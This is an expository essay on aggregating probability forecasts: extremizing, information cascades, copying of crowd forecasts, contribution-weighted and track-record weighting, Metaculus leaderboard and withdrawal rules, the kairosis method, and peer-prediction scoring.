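Extremizing means moving a crowd probability closer to 0 or 1 because the crowd's members are thought to hold separate evidence. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) explains the idea with two coins. A basket holds one fair coin and one with heads on both sides. Somebody draws a coin at random, flips it and gets heads. The two-headed coin is twice as likely as the fair one to land heads, so an observer should now assign a probability of 2/3 to the drawn coin being two-headed.

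Suppose two observers both report 2/3. If they watched the same flip, the best combined forecast is also 2/3. If they watched separate flips, both landed heads, so the odds are 4 to 1 and the best combined forecast is 4/5. The reports are identical either way, so no formula based only on the reports can give the right answer in both cases. A copier is like an observer who watched no flip and repeated someone else's 2/3.

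In *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017), Satopää shows that averages go wrong by giving too little weight to each forecaster's private information, so the common explanation that they count shared information twice isn't quite accurate. Suppose two analysts predict a company's sales, starting from the same typical figure. Both know something that adds 4 million to the prediction. One also knows something that adds 2 million, and the other something that adds 6 million. They predict 6 and 10 million above the typical figure, for an average of 8 million. Combining all their information would give 4 + 2 + 6 = 12 million. The average counts the shared 4 million in full, but only half of each analyst's private information.

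Someone who sees only the two predictions can't separate the shared information from the private information. If the three pieces of information are equally important on average, the best approach is to multiply each prediction by 2/3 and add the results, which gives 10.7. This counts the shared information too much in order to count the private information more. If the second analyst had copied the first, both would predict 6 and the correct combined prediction would be 6, but the rule would give 8.

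The same reasoning explains when a plain average is good enough. At a country fair in 1906, the mean of 787 guesses of an ox's weight was one pound off. Satopää points out that the guessers had all looked at the same ox, so they had little private information that averaging could lose. In the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament on international politics, people knew different things, and moving their average probability away from 50% made it clearly more accurate.

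Satopää and colleagues also work out how much extremizing is appropriate. Their model places each probability on a bell-curve scale where 50% is 0 and 70% is about 0.52, averages the positions, and multiplies the result by a ratio. When N forecasters each have the same amount of information and any two share a fraction λ of it, the typical ratio is

N / (1 + (N − 1)λ),

times a second factor that is never below 1. This has the same form as the effective number of forecasts, with overlapping information in place of correlated errors. If ten forecasters average 70% and share half their information, the ratio is at least 1.8, and the crowd forecast should typically rise to 83% or more. If they share 90% of it, the first factor is 1.1 and the result is 72%. At complete overlap the right answer is the average itself, 70%.

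Copied forecasts increase the overlap, so a platform that chose its ratio on questions where people worked separately would push the crowd forecast too close to 0% or 100% on questions with many copiers. Suppose the crowd forecast is 80% and the event has an 80% chance of happening. If the platform squares the odds, 4 to 1 becomes 16 to 1, or 94%. The expected Brier score then worsens from 0.160 to 0.180, and the expected log score from −0.50 to −0.62.

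In some models but not others, shared information can justify making the average forecast less confident. The model by Satopää and colleagues assumes that everyone interprets their own information correctly. Under that assumption, a small amount of extremizing is more likely to help than to hurt unless everyone knows the same things. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) uses a different model and finds that shared information can justify reducing the average's confidence. Real crowds probably don't fit either model closely enough to settle this from theory.

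Extremizing can also move a forecast in the wrong direction. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (Satopää and Ungar, 2015) gives the example of a region where it rains on 20% of days. If forecasters average 30% for tomorrow, their evidence points towards rain, and the combined forecast should be above 30%. The usual method would lower it, because it lowers any forecast below 50%. On Metaculus, where 60 to 70% of binary questions have resolved No, a crowd forecast of 42% may likewise mean that forecasters think Yes is more likely than usual.

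### Extremizing when everyone can see the crowd forecast

Forecasters who have tested extremizing on Metaculus data disagree about whether it suits a platform where forecasts are public. One of them pooled the forecasts on about 850 resolved questions and found that an extremized average did slightly worse than the ordinary one. Someone then suggested extremizing less, by multiplying the logarithm of the odds by 1.5, and that average performed best on recent questions.

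The person who had run the first test didn't accept this as a reason to extremize, because some adjustment will always improve a crowd's past forecasts unless the crowd is perfectly calibrated. Metaculus's crowd was clearly underconfident before 2020 but much less so afterwards, so an adjustment that suited the earlier years could easily be wrong later. He also argued that extremizing makes more sense when people can't see each other's forecasts, and the least sense for a betting market. Supporters of extremizing replied that the degree of underconfidence should change slowly, so the last 100 questions should be a decent guide to the next 100.

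A fairer test applied adjustments to new questions, each time basing the adjustment on the previous 100. Over roughly 200 questions, the extremized average scored better than the ordinary average and the median, but the margin was too small to distinguish it from either. The leave-one-out study offers some indirect support for extremizing, since forecasts more confident than the Community Prediction tended to improve it and less confident ones tended to harm it. But that study was also retrospective, and the period it covered may have included the years of underconfident predictions.

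Suppose the observers in the coin example watch separate flips, both heads, but the second sees the first's 2/3 before answering. The second can then combine both flips and report 4/5. The average of the two reports is 73%, which is too low, but the newest report is already correct, and extremizing it would count the first flip twice. The Community Prediction resembles this case because it gives most of its weight to recent forecasts by people who could see the earlier ones. How much extremizing it needs, if any, depends on how many of these people added their own evidence to the displayed number and how many only repeated it.

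### Information cascades

Besides diluting or delaying other people's forecasts, copies can stop later forecasters from contributing what they know. Economists call the extreme case an information cascade. The standard models come from two 1992 papers, Banerjee's *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* and *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch.

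In a simple model, people take turns guessing whether the answer to a question is Yes or No. Each has a private clue that is right two thirds of the time, and each can see the earlier guesses but not the clues behind them. The first person follows their own clue. If the second person's clue disagrees with the first guess, the evidence is tied, and we assume they follow their own clue. So if the first two people both guess Yes, the third knows that both had Yes clues and should guess Yes even with a No clue, because two clues outweigh one.

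From then on, guesses add no information. The fourth person knows that the third would have guessed Yes whatever their own clue was, so the fourth also guesses Yes regardless of their clue. Even if a thousand more people guess Yes, all the guesses together contain only the information from two clues.

The first two clues are both right with probability 4/9 and both wrong with probability 1/9. If they differ, the process starts again with the next pair. The crowd therefore settles on the wrong answer one time in five, whereas a majority vote of 100 people who each followed their own clue would almost never be wrong. Joining the cascade is still sensible for each person, because it gives them an 80% chance of being right, compared with 67% if they follow their own clue.

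Forecasting platforms have some protection against cascades because people enter probabilities. If two Yes clues have brought the forecast to 80%, a third person with a No clue would enter 67%, and one with a Yes clue would enter 89%. Later forecasters can infer the clue from the number and use it, so the cascade never starts. This works only if the third person combines their own clue with the earlier ones. Someone who copies the displayed 80% reveals nothing about their clue, just like a person who could only guess Yes or No.

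Displaying the median brings back part of the problem even for careful forecasters, because they can't tell whether 80% comes from 50 separate investigations or from two investigations and 48 copies. If they assume there were 50 investigations, they will give their own evidence too little weight. In the analysis of 626 Metaculus questions, forecasts stayed about as spread out when more people arrived, so complete cascades can't be common there. Partial cascades, in which people move too far towards the crowd, are harder to rule out.

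### What happens when people see each other's answers

*How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) reports the best-known experiment on how seeing other people's answers affects a crowd's estimates. The researchers asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions on subjects such as Swiss geography and crime, and paid them for accuracy. Each student answered every question five times in a row. Between rounds, some saw the group's average, some saw everyone's answers, and some saw neither.

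Answers converged among the students who saw other people's answers, but their collective answer didn't become noticeably more accurate. The range of answers narrowed so much that the truth was more often near its edge or outside it. An outside observer would have taken the agreement as a sign of knowledge, and the students themselves became more confident without good reason.

Farrell (2011) replied in *Social Influence Benefits the Wisdom of Individuals in the Crowd* that the same data showed individuals becoming more accurate when they saw others' answers. The two findings are compatible because a person who is far off improves by moving towards the average, but the average needn't improve if everyone does so. Which result matters more depends on whether the goal is good individual forecasters or a good crowd forecast.

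*Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* (Becker, Brackbill and Centola, 2017) poses a more serious challenge to the general conclusion. In its experiments, groups in which everyone had equal influence became more accurate after exchanging answers. The people who started closest to the truth tended to revise least, so the others moved towards them. When one person had far more influence than the rest, the result depended on whether that person's answer was accurate.

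Neither experiment closely resembles a forecasting platform. The participants estimated fixed quantities in a few quick rounds, with no news between rounds and no time for research. The comparison of equal and unequal influence is probably more useful to platforms, because copying makes influence unequal. The 40 people who copied the first forecast gave its author 41 times as much weight as anyone who forecast independently. To avoid giving the very first forecasts too much weight, Metaculus hides the Community Prediction when a question first opens.

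## Weighting people by accuracy or by contribution

Once questions have resolved, a platform can check whose forecasts were useful and give those people more weight on later questions. The weight can depend on how accurate a person's own forecasts were (a track-record weight) or on how much those forecasts improved the crowd forecast (a contribution weight). Someone who always copies a good crowd forecast gets a large track-record weight, even though the crowd would have done just as well without them.

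Both methods assume that skill lasts from one set of questions to the next. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, describe the opposite assumption, the Random Expert Hypothesis, which holds that experts differ in past performance only by chance, so there is no reason to weight them differently. In forecasting tournaments, skill seems to last. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, found that accuracy in the previous season was the best of several predictors of who would forecast well in a season of the Good Judgment Project's tournament. But a forecaster who copies the crowd will also stay accurate for as long as the crowd does.

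### The contribution-weighted model

Budescu and Chen (2014), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, proposed a way to calculate contribution weights. For binary questions it works as follows:

1. Take the mean of everyone's forecasts on each resolved question i and score it as Sᵢ = 100 × (1 − Brier score). A perfect forecast scores 100 and a forecast of 50% scores 75.
2. Remove person j, take the mean of the remaining forecasts and score it the same way. Call this score Sᵢ⁻ʲ.
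3. Average the difference over the Nⱼ questions that person j answered. The result is the person's contribution, Cⱼ = Σᵢ(Sᵢ − Sᵢ⁻ʲ) / Nⱼ.
4. Give everyone whose contribution is zero or negative a weight of zero. Give everyone else the weight wⱼ = Cⱼ / ΣC, where the sum runs over the positive contributions only.

The crowd forecast on the next question is the weighted mean.

### A copier on three questions

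Suppose Farah, Goran and Hilda forecast independently, and Ivo always enters the mean of the other three.

| Question | Farah | Goran | Hilda | Ivo | Mean of all four | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 40% | Yes |
| 2 | 60% | 20% | 10% | 30% | 30% | No |
| 3 | 60% | 90% | 90% | 80% | 80% | Yes |

To weight people by track record, we can make each person's weight inversely proportional to their average Brier score. This is close to a standard rule for combining forecasts, which is optimal when people's errors are independent.

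| Person | Average Brier score | Track-record weight | Contribution | Contribution weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farah | 0.203 | 23% | +1.93 | 74% |
| Goran | 0.230 | 20% | −1.33 | 0% |
| Hilda | 0.170 | 28% | +0.67 | 26% |
| Ivo | 0.163 | 29% | 0 | 0% |

Ivo has the best Brier score and the largest track-record weight. His contribution is exactly zero because removing him never changes the mean.

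Ivo's good score follows from how the Brier score works. The Brier score of a mean forecast always equals the average Brier score of the people in it minus the variance of their forecasts. The other three people's scores average 0.201 and the variance averages 0.038, so Ivo, who copies their mean, scores 0.163. Anyone who copies the mean will therefore beat the average score of the people they copy whenever those people disagree.

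Farah is less accurate than Hilda but has a much larger contribution, most of it from the first question. Without her, the mean on that question would have been 30%, and the crowd's score would have dropped from 64 to 51. She made the crowd worse on the other two questions, but only by 5 and 2 points. The crowd was already close to the truth on those questions, and a small change in a small error hardly affects a squared score.

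Suppose that on a fourth question Farah says 80%, Goran 20% and Hilda 50%, so Ivo enters 50%. The track-record weights give a crowd forecast of 51%, and the contribution weights give 72%. Three questions are far too few to justify trusting Farah this much.

Ivo also makes the others' contributions look smaller, because his forecast still contains a third of Farah's after she is removed. Farah's contribution would have been 3.5 without Ivo in the crowd. But Hilda's contribution shrinks by a similar proportion, so the weights hardly change.

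### Why a real copier's contribution isn't exactly zero

Ivo's contribution is zero only if he copies the final forecasts. Suppose he copies 40% on the first question, and the others then raise their forecasts to an average of 70% in response to news. With Ivo's old forecast included, the mean is only 62.5%. His contribution is −5.1 if the event happens and +9.9 if it doesn't. If such events happen 70% of the time, as the others now think, his contribution averages about −0.6.

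That small average is hard to distinguish from luck. It would reach twice its standard error only after roughly 600 such questions. After 40, Ivo would still have about a 30% chance of a positive average, in which case the model would give him a weight.

A copier's contribution deviates more from zero when the crowd forecast is a median. If Farah, Goran and Hilda say 70%, 20% and 30%, the median is 30%, and adding Ivo's copy leaves it at 30%. If a fifth person then enters 80%, the median stays at 30% with Ivo but would be 50% without him. His contribution is −24 if the event happens and +16 if it doesn't, although he did no work. For the same reason, exact copies of the median sometimes had large effects in the leave-one-out study of the Community Prediction.

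Budescu and Chen averaged people's final forecasts, and 90% of their forecasters never revised. They found almost no correlation between how early people forecast and how much they contributed. On a platform where people revise often and the crowd forecast is a median, timing could matter much more.

Contribution weights also give people a reason to exaggerate if they know about the weights and want a large one. Suppose the other three forecasts average 40% and Farah believes 70%. She brings the mean closest to 70% by entering 100%. Vitali and Pinson (2025) note in *Probabilistic Prediction Markets with Intermittent Contributions* that paying people for their contributions captures the value of their information, but is hard to reconcile with honest reporting and a balanced budget. The payments they discuss use Shapley values, which average a person's contribution over all the smaller crowds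 they could have joined. In the example, Shapley values would give Ivo a positive reward, because his copy adds some of what Farah knew to a crowd without her.

### Tests on volunteers and professional economists

Budescu and Chen first tested their model on data from Forecasting ACE, a website where volunteers chose which events to forecast. By January 2012, 1,233 people had forecast on 104 events. The model used only the 420 who had forecast at least ten. To predict each event, the researchers calculated the weights from all the other events.

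| Method | Average score | As a Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution weights | 88.26 | 0.117 |
| Positive contributors, equally weighted | 86.46 | 0.135 |
| Unweighted mean of the 420 | 83.73 | 0.163 |
| Unweighted mean of all 1,233 | 83.62 | 0.164 |
| Track-record weights, 220 people | 80.07 | 0.199 |
| Track-record weights, all 420 | 77.35 | 0.227 |

Weighting people by contribution gave an error 28% lower than the unweighted mean's. About 60% of this improvement came from dropping the people with zero or negative contributions, nearly half of the 420. The rest came from weighting the others unequally.

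The poor result for track-record weights is puzzling. Weights proportional to people's scores would have been nearly equal (between 24% and 26% in the example with Ivo) and could hardly have made the crowd this much worse. The actual weights must have been more unequal, but the paper doesn't give the formula. Budescu and Chen explain the result by saying that absolute scores don't distinguish people well when nearly everyone is right or nearly everyone is wrong. The volunteers also chose their own questions, so a high score could mean that someone had picked easy ones. A contribution partly corrects for this because it compares two crowd forecasts on the same question. But a Peer score would too, so the test doesn't show that contribution is better than every measure of accuracy.

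A fairer test covered 90 new events from early 2012, with weights based only on events that had already resolved. Contribution weighting beat the unweighted mean on 71 of them. The paper reports an improvement of 39%, but the average scores in its table, 83.56 and 87.90, imply an improvement of 26% under the paper's earlier formula. On the 16 economic events, contribution weighting did worse than the unweighted mean.

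The researchers then applied the model to professional economists' forecasts of European inflation and growth from 1999 to 2011. Spreading the probability equally over the seven possible ranges would have scored 57.15. For inflation, the unweighted mean scored 57.86 and the contribution weights 60.97. For growth, the same two methods scored 53.39 and 54.48, both worse than the equal spread, since weighting can't help much when none of the forecasters know much.

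Contributions in one subject were also a weak predictor of contributions in the other. Of the economists, 27% had positive contributions to both forecasts and 32% had negative contributions to both, so 59% were consistent, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

Some of the model's gains may come from making the crowd forecast more extreme rather than from identifying better forecasters. As in the leave-one-out study, the people who improve a crowd forecast are often more confident than the crowd. Dropping everyone else makes the forecast more extreme, which often improves an underconfident average anyway. Budescu and Chen's comparison didn't include an extremized mean, so it can't separate the two effects.

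### The Good Judgment Project data

*Validating the Contribution-Weighted Model* (Chen, Budescu and colleagues, 2016) repeated the test on data from a much larger tournament. The slides *Good Judgment Project and the Contribution Weighted Model* (Chen, Lakshmikanth and colleagues) give results for two seasons and eight groups of 80 to 157 people. Some people worked alone and others in teams, and some received training or help from professional coaches. The analysis included only people who had answered at least 20 questions.

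| Season and group | Unweighted mean | Track-record weights | Contribution weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13, individuals, untrained | 87.98 | 90.69 | 94.08 |
| 2012–13, individuals, trained | 90.61 | 92.84 | 96.64 |
| 2012–13, teams, untrained | 90.77 | 93.40 | 95.20 |
| 2012–13, teams, trained | 93.12 | 95.20 | 97.23 |
| 2013–14, individuals, untrained | 89.82 | 91.83 | 93.67 |
| 2013–14, individuals, trained | 90.67 | 92.38 | 93.33 |
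| 2013–14, teams without coaches | 95.30 | 95.67 | 95.77 |
| 2013–14, teams with coaches | 95.13 | 95.09 | 95.67 |

Contribution weights did best in all eight groups. Track-record weights beat the unweighted mean in seven of them, contrary to the earlier finding that they make a crowd's forecasts less accurate. In the 2013–14 teams, the gain from any weighting was only about 0.005 on the Brier scale. Perhaps team members had already shared what they knew, so they differed less and weighting had less effect.

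The model also worked well with few people. With only the 20 top contributors and 25 practice questions, it scored 95.29 on 36 further questions, at less than half the estimated cost of using everyone. It still worked well when the researchers added simulated dishonest forecasters. That is encouraging for resistance to sabotage but weak evidence about copying, because a dishonest forecaster who makes the crowd worse soon has a clearly negative contribution, while a copier's contribution stays near zero and may be slightly positive or negative.

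### The best forecasters against everyone else

A simpler approach is to use only the forecasters with the best records. A Metaculus employee tested this on 1,033 binary questions with at least 50 forecasters each. For each question, the employee ranked forecasters by their reputation when the question opened, then calculated the Community Prediction using only the top 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 or 30, and again using everyone else.

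The best forecasters never clearly beat the full Community Prediction. Select groups of five did worse than everyone else combined. Groups of 20 or more beat the rest on questions with fewer than 200 forecasters. On questions with more than 200, the rest did better on average, whatever the size of the select group. Removing the 5 to 30 people with the worst reputations made the Community Prediction slightly less accurate. New users started with a slightly negative reputation, so this may have removed newcomers more than bad forecasters.

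These results don't show that skill is unimportant. The analysis scored forecasts over each question's whole lifetime, so ten good forecasters who forecast once and never updated would do badly over two years against a crowd in which somebody was always updating. The reputation score was also a doubtful measure of skill, because it depended on points earned relative to other users, and people who forecast late in a question's life usually earned fewer. And since the Community Prediction beats most individuals, people who stayed close to it would have gained reputation. A group selected by reputation may therefore contain many people who copied the Community Prediction and couldn't improve much on it.

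The Metaculus Prediction gave more weight to people with better records, adjusted for each person's over- or underconfidence, and extremized the result. In the comparison of the best forecasters with the rest, it mostly outperformed every other method. But the advantage was very small. For questions that resolved in 2021, Metaculus reports Brier scores of 0.107 for the Metaculus Prediction and 0.108 for the Community Prediction. Metaculus deprecated the Metaculus Prediction in November 2024, though its history is still visible in a tool for comparing aggregates.

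The gain of about 1% isn't directly comparable with Budescu and Chen's 28%, which was measured against a plain mean of final forecasts. The Community Prediction left less room for improvement because it already gives little weight to old forecasts and limits the effect of outliers. The Metaculus Prediction was also extremized, so the 0.001 difference doesn't show how much the weights themselves helped. The same problem applies to the Good Judgment Project's winning forecasts, which, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, gave more weight to people who did better on various metrics and were then extremized.

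### Luck in short records

When Metaculus designed its leaderboards, it found how misleading short records can be. It first ranked people by average Peer score, and the top places went to people who had forecast on fewer than five questions and been extremely lucky. It then tried a minimum of 30 questions, but the leaders had all answered between 30 and 40, so the top places still went to people who had barely met the minimum.

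If everyone were equally skilled and Peer scores varied only by luck, with a standard deviation of 50 per question, the best average among 1,000 people who had each answered four questions would be around +81. Among 1,000 people who had each answered 100 questions, it would be around +16. A ranking that mixed the two groups would therefore put people who had answered only four questions at the top.

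Metaculus solved this by adding imaginary questions with a score of zero until everyone has at least 40. Zero is the average Peer score, so this treats people as average until they show otherwise. Someone with four questions averaging +81 now gets 4 × 81 / 40 ≈ +8, and someone with 100 questions keeps their +16. The adjustment barely changes the score of someone with 39 questions, whom a 40-question minimum would exclude.

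The same adjustment would work for track-record weights. For contribution weights, zeros alone aren't enough, because someone whose contribution is exactly zero gets no weight, so a newcomer wouldn't count until a question resolved. Budescu and Chen suggest starting people at an equal share and gradually moving them to a weight based on their own contribution as results come in. A new copier would also start with an equal share, and there may be no way to avoid this without excluding new researchers too.

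### Why a simple average is hard to beat

The main objection to weighting is that it overfits, treating luck in past results as skill. Su, Guo and Zhang (2026), in *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts*, review decades of studies in which the simple mean was competitive with far more sophisticated methods. The simple mean doesn't require estimating any weights. A method that fully accounts for how 100 people's errors are related must estimate 100 variances and 4,950 correlations, which can't be done reliably with a few dozen resolved questions. Estimating one number per person is easier, but the resulting weights can also be unstable when track records are short.

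Overfitting does less harm when people's errors are similar. If 100 equally good forecasters had measured contributions that differed only by luck, the contribution-weighted model would drop about half of them and give the others unequal weights for no good reason. If their errors were independent, the weighted crowd would be worth only about 32 independent forecasts instead of 100. But if the errors had a correlation of 0.1, the full crowd would be worth about 9 independent forecasts and the weighted one about 8. Highly correlated errors are probably why Budescu and Chen could safely discard so many people.

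Su and colleagues limit overfitting by combining past records with current forecasts of a quantity such as sales or inflation. In one version, they choose the weights wᵢ that minimize

Σ wᵢ²(xᵢ − x̄)² + λ Σ (wᵢ − sᵢ)²,

where xᵢ is a person's forecast, x̄ is the center of the crowd and sᵢ is the weight suggested by the person's record. A larger λ makes the records matter more. The method outperformed the leading alternatives on Walmart sales and on a long-running survey of economic forecasters, including methods that used only records or only current forecasts.

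This method would be risky for a crowd with many copiers. The first term penalizes distance from the center, so with that term alone, a copier who enters the center exactly would get all the weight. The records would have to counteract this, but if sᵢ were based on accuracy, they would favor the copier too. Basing sᵢ on contribution might work better, but the published tests covered sales and economic indicators and didn't examine copying.

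*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) also supports the idea behind contribution weights. It concludes that learned weights improve crowds of language models mainly by combining models whose errors offset each other, rather than by finding the few best models and ignoring the others. A model with a mediocre score can therefore deserve a large weight if it tends to be right where the others are wrong, as Farah was on the first question.

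People on real platforms also skip questions. *Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation* (2026) notes that most advanced methods for combining forecasts need the same people to answer every time, and it uses equal weights as a benchmark because they are hard to beat. The contribution-weighted model can handle skipped questions because it averages each person's contribution over the questions they answered. But two people's contributions may then come from entirely different questions and crowds, and neither person's weight is very informative until enough of those questions have resolved.

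## Weights and filters that need no resolved questions

A platform can't calculate track-record or contribution weights until questions resolve, which may take years, and newcomers have no record. From the first day, though, it can track when people forecast, how often they return and how their answers compare with everyone else's. Several methods use only this information to try to discount low-effort forecasts.

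### Removing forecasts near the median

The most direct filter drops every forecast close to the displayed median. Suppose that median is 20%. Ten people research the question and enter 5%, 10%, 18%, 19%, 20%, 20%, 21%, 22%, 60% and 80%, and three others copy the 20%. A filter that drops everything within 2 points of the median removes the three copies, but also six of the ten researched forecasts.

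| Forecasts included | Number | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers only | 10 | 20% | 27.5% |
| Researchers and copiers | 13 | 20% | 25.8% |
| After the filter | 4 | 35% | 38.8% |

The filter moves the median by 15 points, although the copies hadn't moved it. Most of the researchers agreed on roughly 20%, but the filter discards their forecasts and keeps those of the four people who disagreed most. If the event really has a 20% chance, the expected Brier score worsens from 0.160 to 0.183.

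Counting near-median forecasts at half weight would do less damage. The median would stay at 20% and the mean would be 28.8%, but the copies would keep half their influence. A copier who knows the rule can easily evade either version by entering 23%.

It makes more sense to look at one person's forecasts on many questions. If a careful forecaster exactly matches the displayed number one time in ten, the chance of at least eight matches in 20 questions is about 1 in 2,400. The platform would have to leave out questions on which nearly everyone says 1%. Even then, some people who often match the displayed number would have done their research and sensibly deferred to the crowd.

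### Minimum activity and time spent

Requiring a minimum number of forecasts excludes people who try the site once and never return. It does little against copiers, who can meet the minimum faster than anyone who does research.

Requiring a minimum number of questions can even attract low-effort forecasts if forecasters are rewarded for reaching it. In the Good Judgment Project's tournament, which ran from 2011 to 2015, volunteers received a gift certificate if they forecast on at least 25 questions. It was worth $150 in the first two seasons and $250 in the last two. Its value didn't depend on accuracy, so volunteers could qualify with 25 quick guesses.

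Time spent on a question is a more direct sign of effort. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) lists deliberation time among the predictors of accuracy in the same tournament. But a website can only measure how long a page stays open, which misses reading done elsewhere and includes time when the forecaster is away from the screen.

### How often people update

*Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people's updating habits reveal their skill, partly because some questions, such as those about disruptive technologies, resolve too late for a track record to help. The study analyzed more than 400,000 forecasts on almost 500 questions from the Good Judgment Project.

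They measured how often people updated, how large the changes were, and how often people confirmed a forecast by re-entering the same number. Suppose someone gives a 25% chance that a president will leave office by a certain date, later enters 25% again, then moves to 45% and finally to 9%. The update frequency is 3, which includes the first forecast but not the repeat. The average change is 28 points, and one forecast in four is a confirmation.

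The most accurate forecasters made frequent, small updates. Less skilled forecasters tended to confirm their first judgment or to make rare, large changes. Frequent updaters also looked at more information and improved over time, so update frequency seems to be a reasonable sign of effort. People who made small updates were more accurate because their initial forecasts were better, which suggests that update size reflects ability more than effort.

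The researchers also randomly assigned about half of the forecasters to an hour of training. They report in Scientific American that the trained group then updated more often, in smaller steps, and was more accurate. Because the training changed both the updating habits and the accuracy, this doesn't show that a platform could make people more accurate by telling them to update more often.

The main problem with using these habits as weights is that the forecasters in this study couldn't see one another's forecasts. On a platform that displays the crowd forecast, someone who copies it as it moves from 40% to 42%, 41% and 43% makes three updates averaging less than 2 points. That record resembles an excellent forecaster's, and a program that copied the crowd forecast every hour would appear even better.

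The findings on confirmations may not apply to other platforms either. In the tournament, a forecast stood until the person changed it, so nobody had to enter the same number twice. On Metaculus, a careful forecaster who still believes 25% has a good reason to reaffirm it, because it may otherwise lapse.

### Automatic withdrawal

By default, Metaculus withdraws a forecast after 10% of the question's lifetime unless the forecaster updates or reaffirms it. That is three days for a one-month question and a year for a ten-year question. Forecasters get an email reminder before the withdrawal and can change the percentage in their settings. They are still scored for the time the forecast stood, but earn nothing from the withdrawal until they enter a new one.

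The rule is meant to remove neglected forecasts, but it can also remove good ones. In an example from Metaculus, Alex says 80%, Bailey 60% and Cedar 20%, so the crowd forecast is 60%. When Bailey withdraws, the crowd forecast falls to 50%, although nobody has changed their mind. The effect would be the same if Bailey still believed 60% but had missed the email.

Removing old forecasts makes the crowd forecast more vulnerable to new copies of the displayed median, even on busy binary questions, where the oldest 50 of 100 forecasts hold less than 4% of the weight. When those 50 lapse, the formula renumbers the remaining forecasts from 1, and the newest 12 then hold about 65% of the weight instead of 50%. If all 12 are copies, they can keep the median where it is whatever the other 38 people think.

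Withdrawal also does nothing about copiers who reaffirm their forecasts before they lapse.

### Excluding bots

Metaculus's default exclusion of bots keeps a thousand accounts running the same model from outvoting the human forecasters, whose errors are probably less alike.

Excluding bot accounts deprives the crowd forecast of any useful information in the good bots' forecasts. The results in *AIA Forecaster* suggest that even a bot that is less accurate than the market can add information to the market's forecast. Excluding bot accounts also misses people who ask a language model for a probability and enter it themselves. Bots are now accurate enough that including a few different ones, with a limit on their combined weight, might work better than excluding them all, though that would need testing.

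### How kairosis finds the last change of opinion

Metaculus's withdrawal rule depends on the calendar, so it treats an old forecast the same way whether or not anything has happened since. *Kairosis* presents a method, also called kairosis, that instead looks for the last time the crowd's opinion changed, and gives less weight to forecasts made before then. It works as follows:

1. Put the forecasts in order of arrival and sort them into five ranges: 0–20%, 20–40% and so on.
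2. Treat each point in the sequence as a possible last change, and count how many forecasts fall in each range before and after it.
3. Calculate how probable those counts would be if the forecasts on each side followed their own stable pattern. The result is higher when each side is concentrated in a few ranges.
4. Multiply by a starting probability that favors recent changes. It shrinks by 10% for each forecast further back.
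5. Rescale the results to add up to 1. Each is now the probability that the last change happened at that point.
6. Weight each forecast by the probability that the last change happened before it, and take the weighted median of the original forecasts.

For the N forecasts after a possible change, with n₁ to n₅ of them in the five ranges, the probability in the third step is

4! × n₁! × n₂! × n₃! × n₄! × n₅! / (N + 4)!

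The formula gives a probability of 1/126 if five forecasts all fall in one range and 1/15,120 if they fall in five different ranges, which makes agreement 120 times as probable as an even spread. The method also adds imaginary forecasts, spread evenly over the ranges, to those made before the change, because a long history may contain several periods of different opinion.

The paper's worked example has three possible change points, with probabilities of 0.5%, 95.9% and 3.7%. Forecasts made between the first two points get a weight of about 0.005, those made between the last two get about 0.96, and later forecasts get 1.

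A real example is a Metaculus question from May 2017 on whether Donald Trump would be president in 2019. Many forecasts arrived in early August 2017, and they were higher than the earlier ones. As of October, kairosis gave forecasts from before August weights below 0.25 and later ones weights between 0.8 and 1. Without the August shift, the weights would have declined gradually as forecasts got older.

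### Tests of kairosis

The researchers tested kairosis on 650 binary Metaculus questions, which on average were open for 145 days and had 893 forecasts. They calculated each crowd forecast at an early, a middle and a late point.

| Weighted median | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Kairosis | 0.137 |
| Equal weights | 0.143 |
| Newest 20% of forecasts only | 0.143 |
| Exponential decay | 0.151 |

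Kairosis was the only method that beat the equally weighted median on all four of the paper's relative scores. In a question-by-question comparison with the median, it reduced the Brier score by an average of 6%, with a reported uncertainty of about 1 percentage point. Changing its settings within a wide range hardly affected the results. On more than 200 questions about quantities, the gain was 4%, with an uncertainty of nearly 3 percentage points, so it could be due to chance.

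The gain on binary questions is probably real, but it doesn't show that Metaculus should switch to kairosis. The paper didn't compare kairosis with the Community Prediction's own weights. Its data also lacked forecaster identities, so someone who updated five times was counted five times, whereas the Community Prediction keeps only each person's latest forecast.

Kairosis can also treat the start of copying as news. Suppose ten people forecast independently, entering 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% and then the same five numbers again. The next ten people all copy the displayed median of 50%. There has been no news, but the forecasts have changed from varied to identical. With the paper's settings, the most probable change point is when the copying begins, and the ten copies get about 92% of the total weight. They would get 74% under exponential decay and 50% with equal weights.

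The crowd forecast is 50% either way. But the ten copies leave the independent forecasts with little weight, and they also dilute the forecast of anyone who joins with new information.

### Scoring people against one another

Other methods compare people's answers instead of their timing. In *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, Wang, Liu and Chen (2019) estimate each person's accuracy before any question has resolved. They test five such estimates, which they call peer assessment scores.

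One of the five replaces the unknown outcome with a random stand-in. For each question, a computer draws Yes or No, using the other people's average probability as the chance of a Yes. The stand-in is sometimes wrong, but the method estimates how often from the pattern of forecasts across all the questions, and corrects for it. If the stand-in is wrong with probability e whichever way the question turns out, the corrected Brier score is

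[(1 − e) × A − e × B] / (1 − 2e),

where A is the forecaster's Brier score if the stand-in is right and B is their score if it's wrong.

Suppose e is 20%, a forecaster says 80%, and the event will happen, so the true Brier score is 0.04. The corrected score is −0.16 when the stand-in is Yes, which happens four times out of five, and 0.84 when it is No. These average to exactly 0.04, so over many questions the average corrected score approaches the forecaster's true accuracy.

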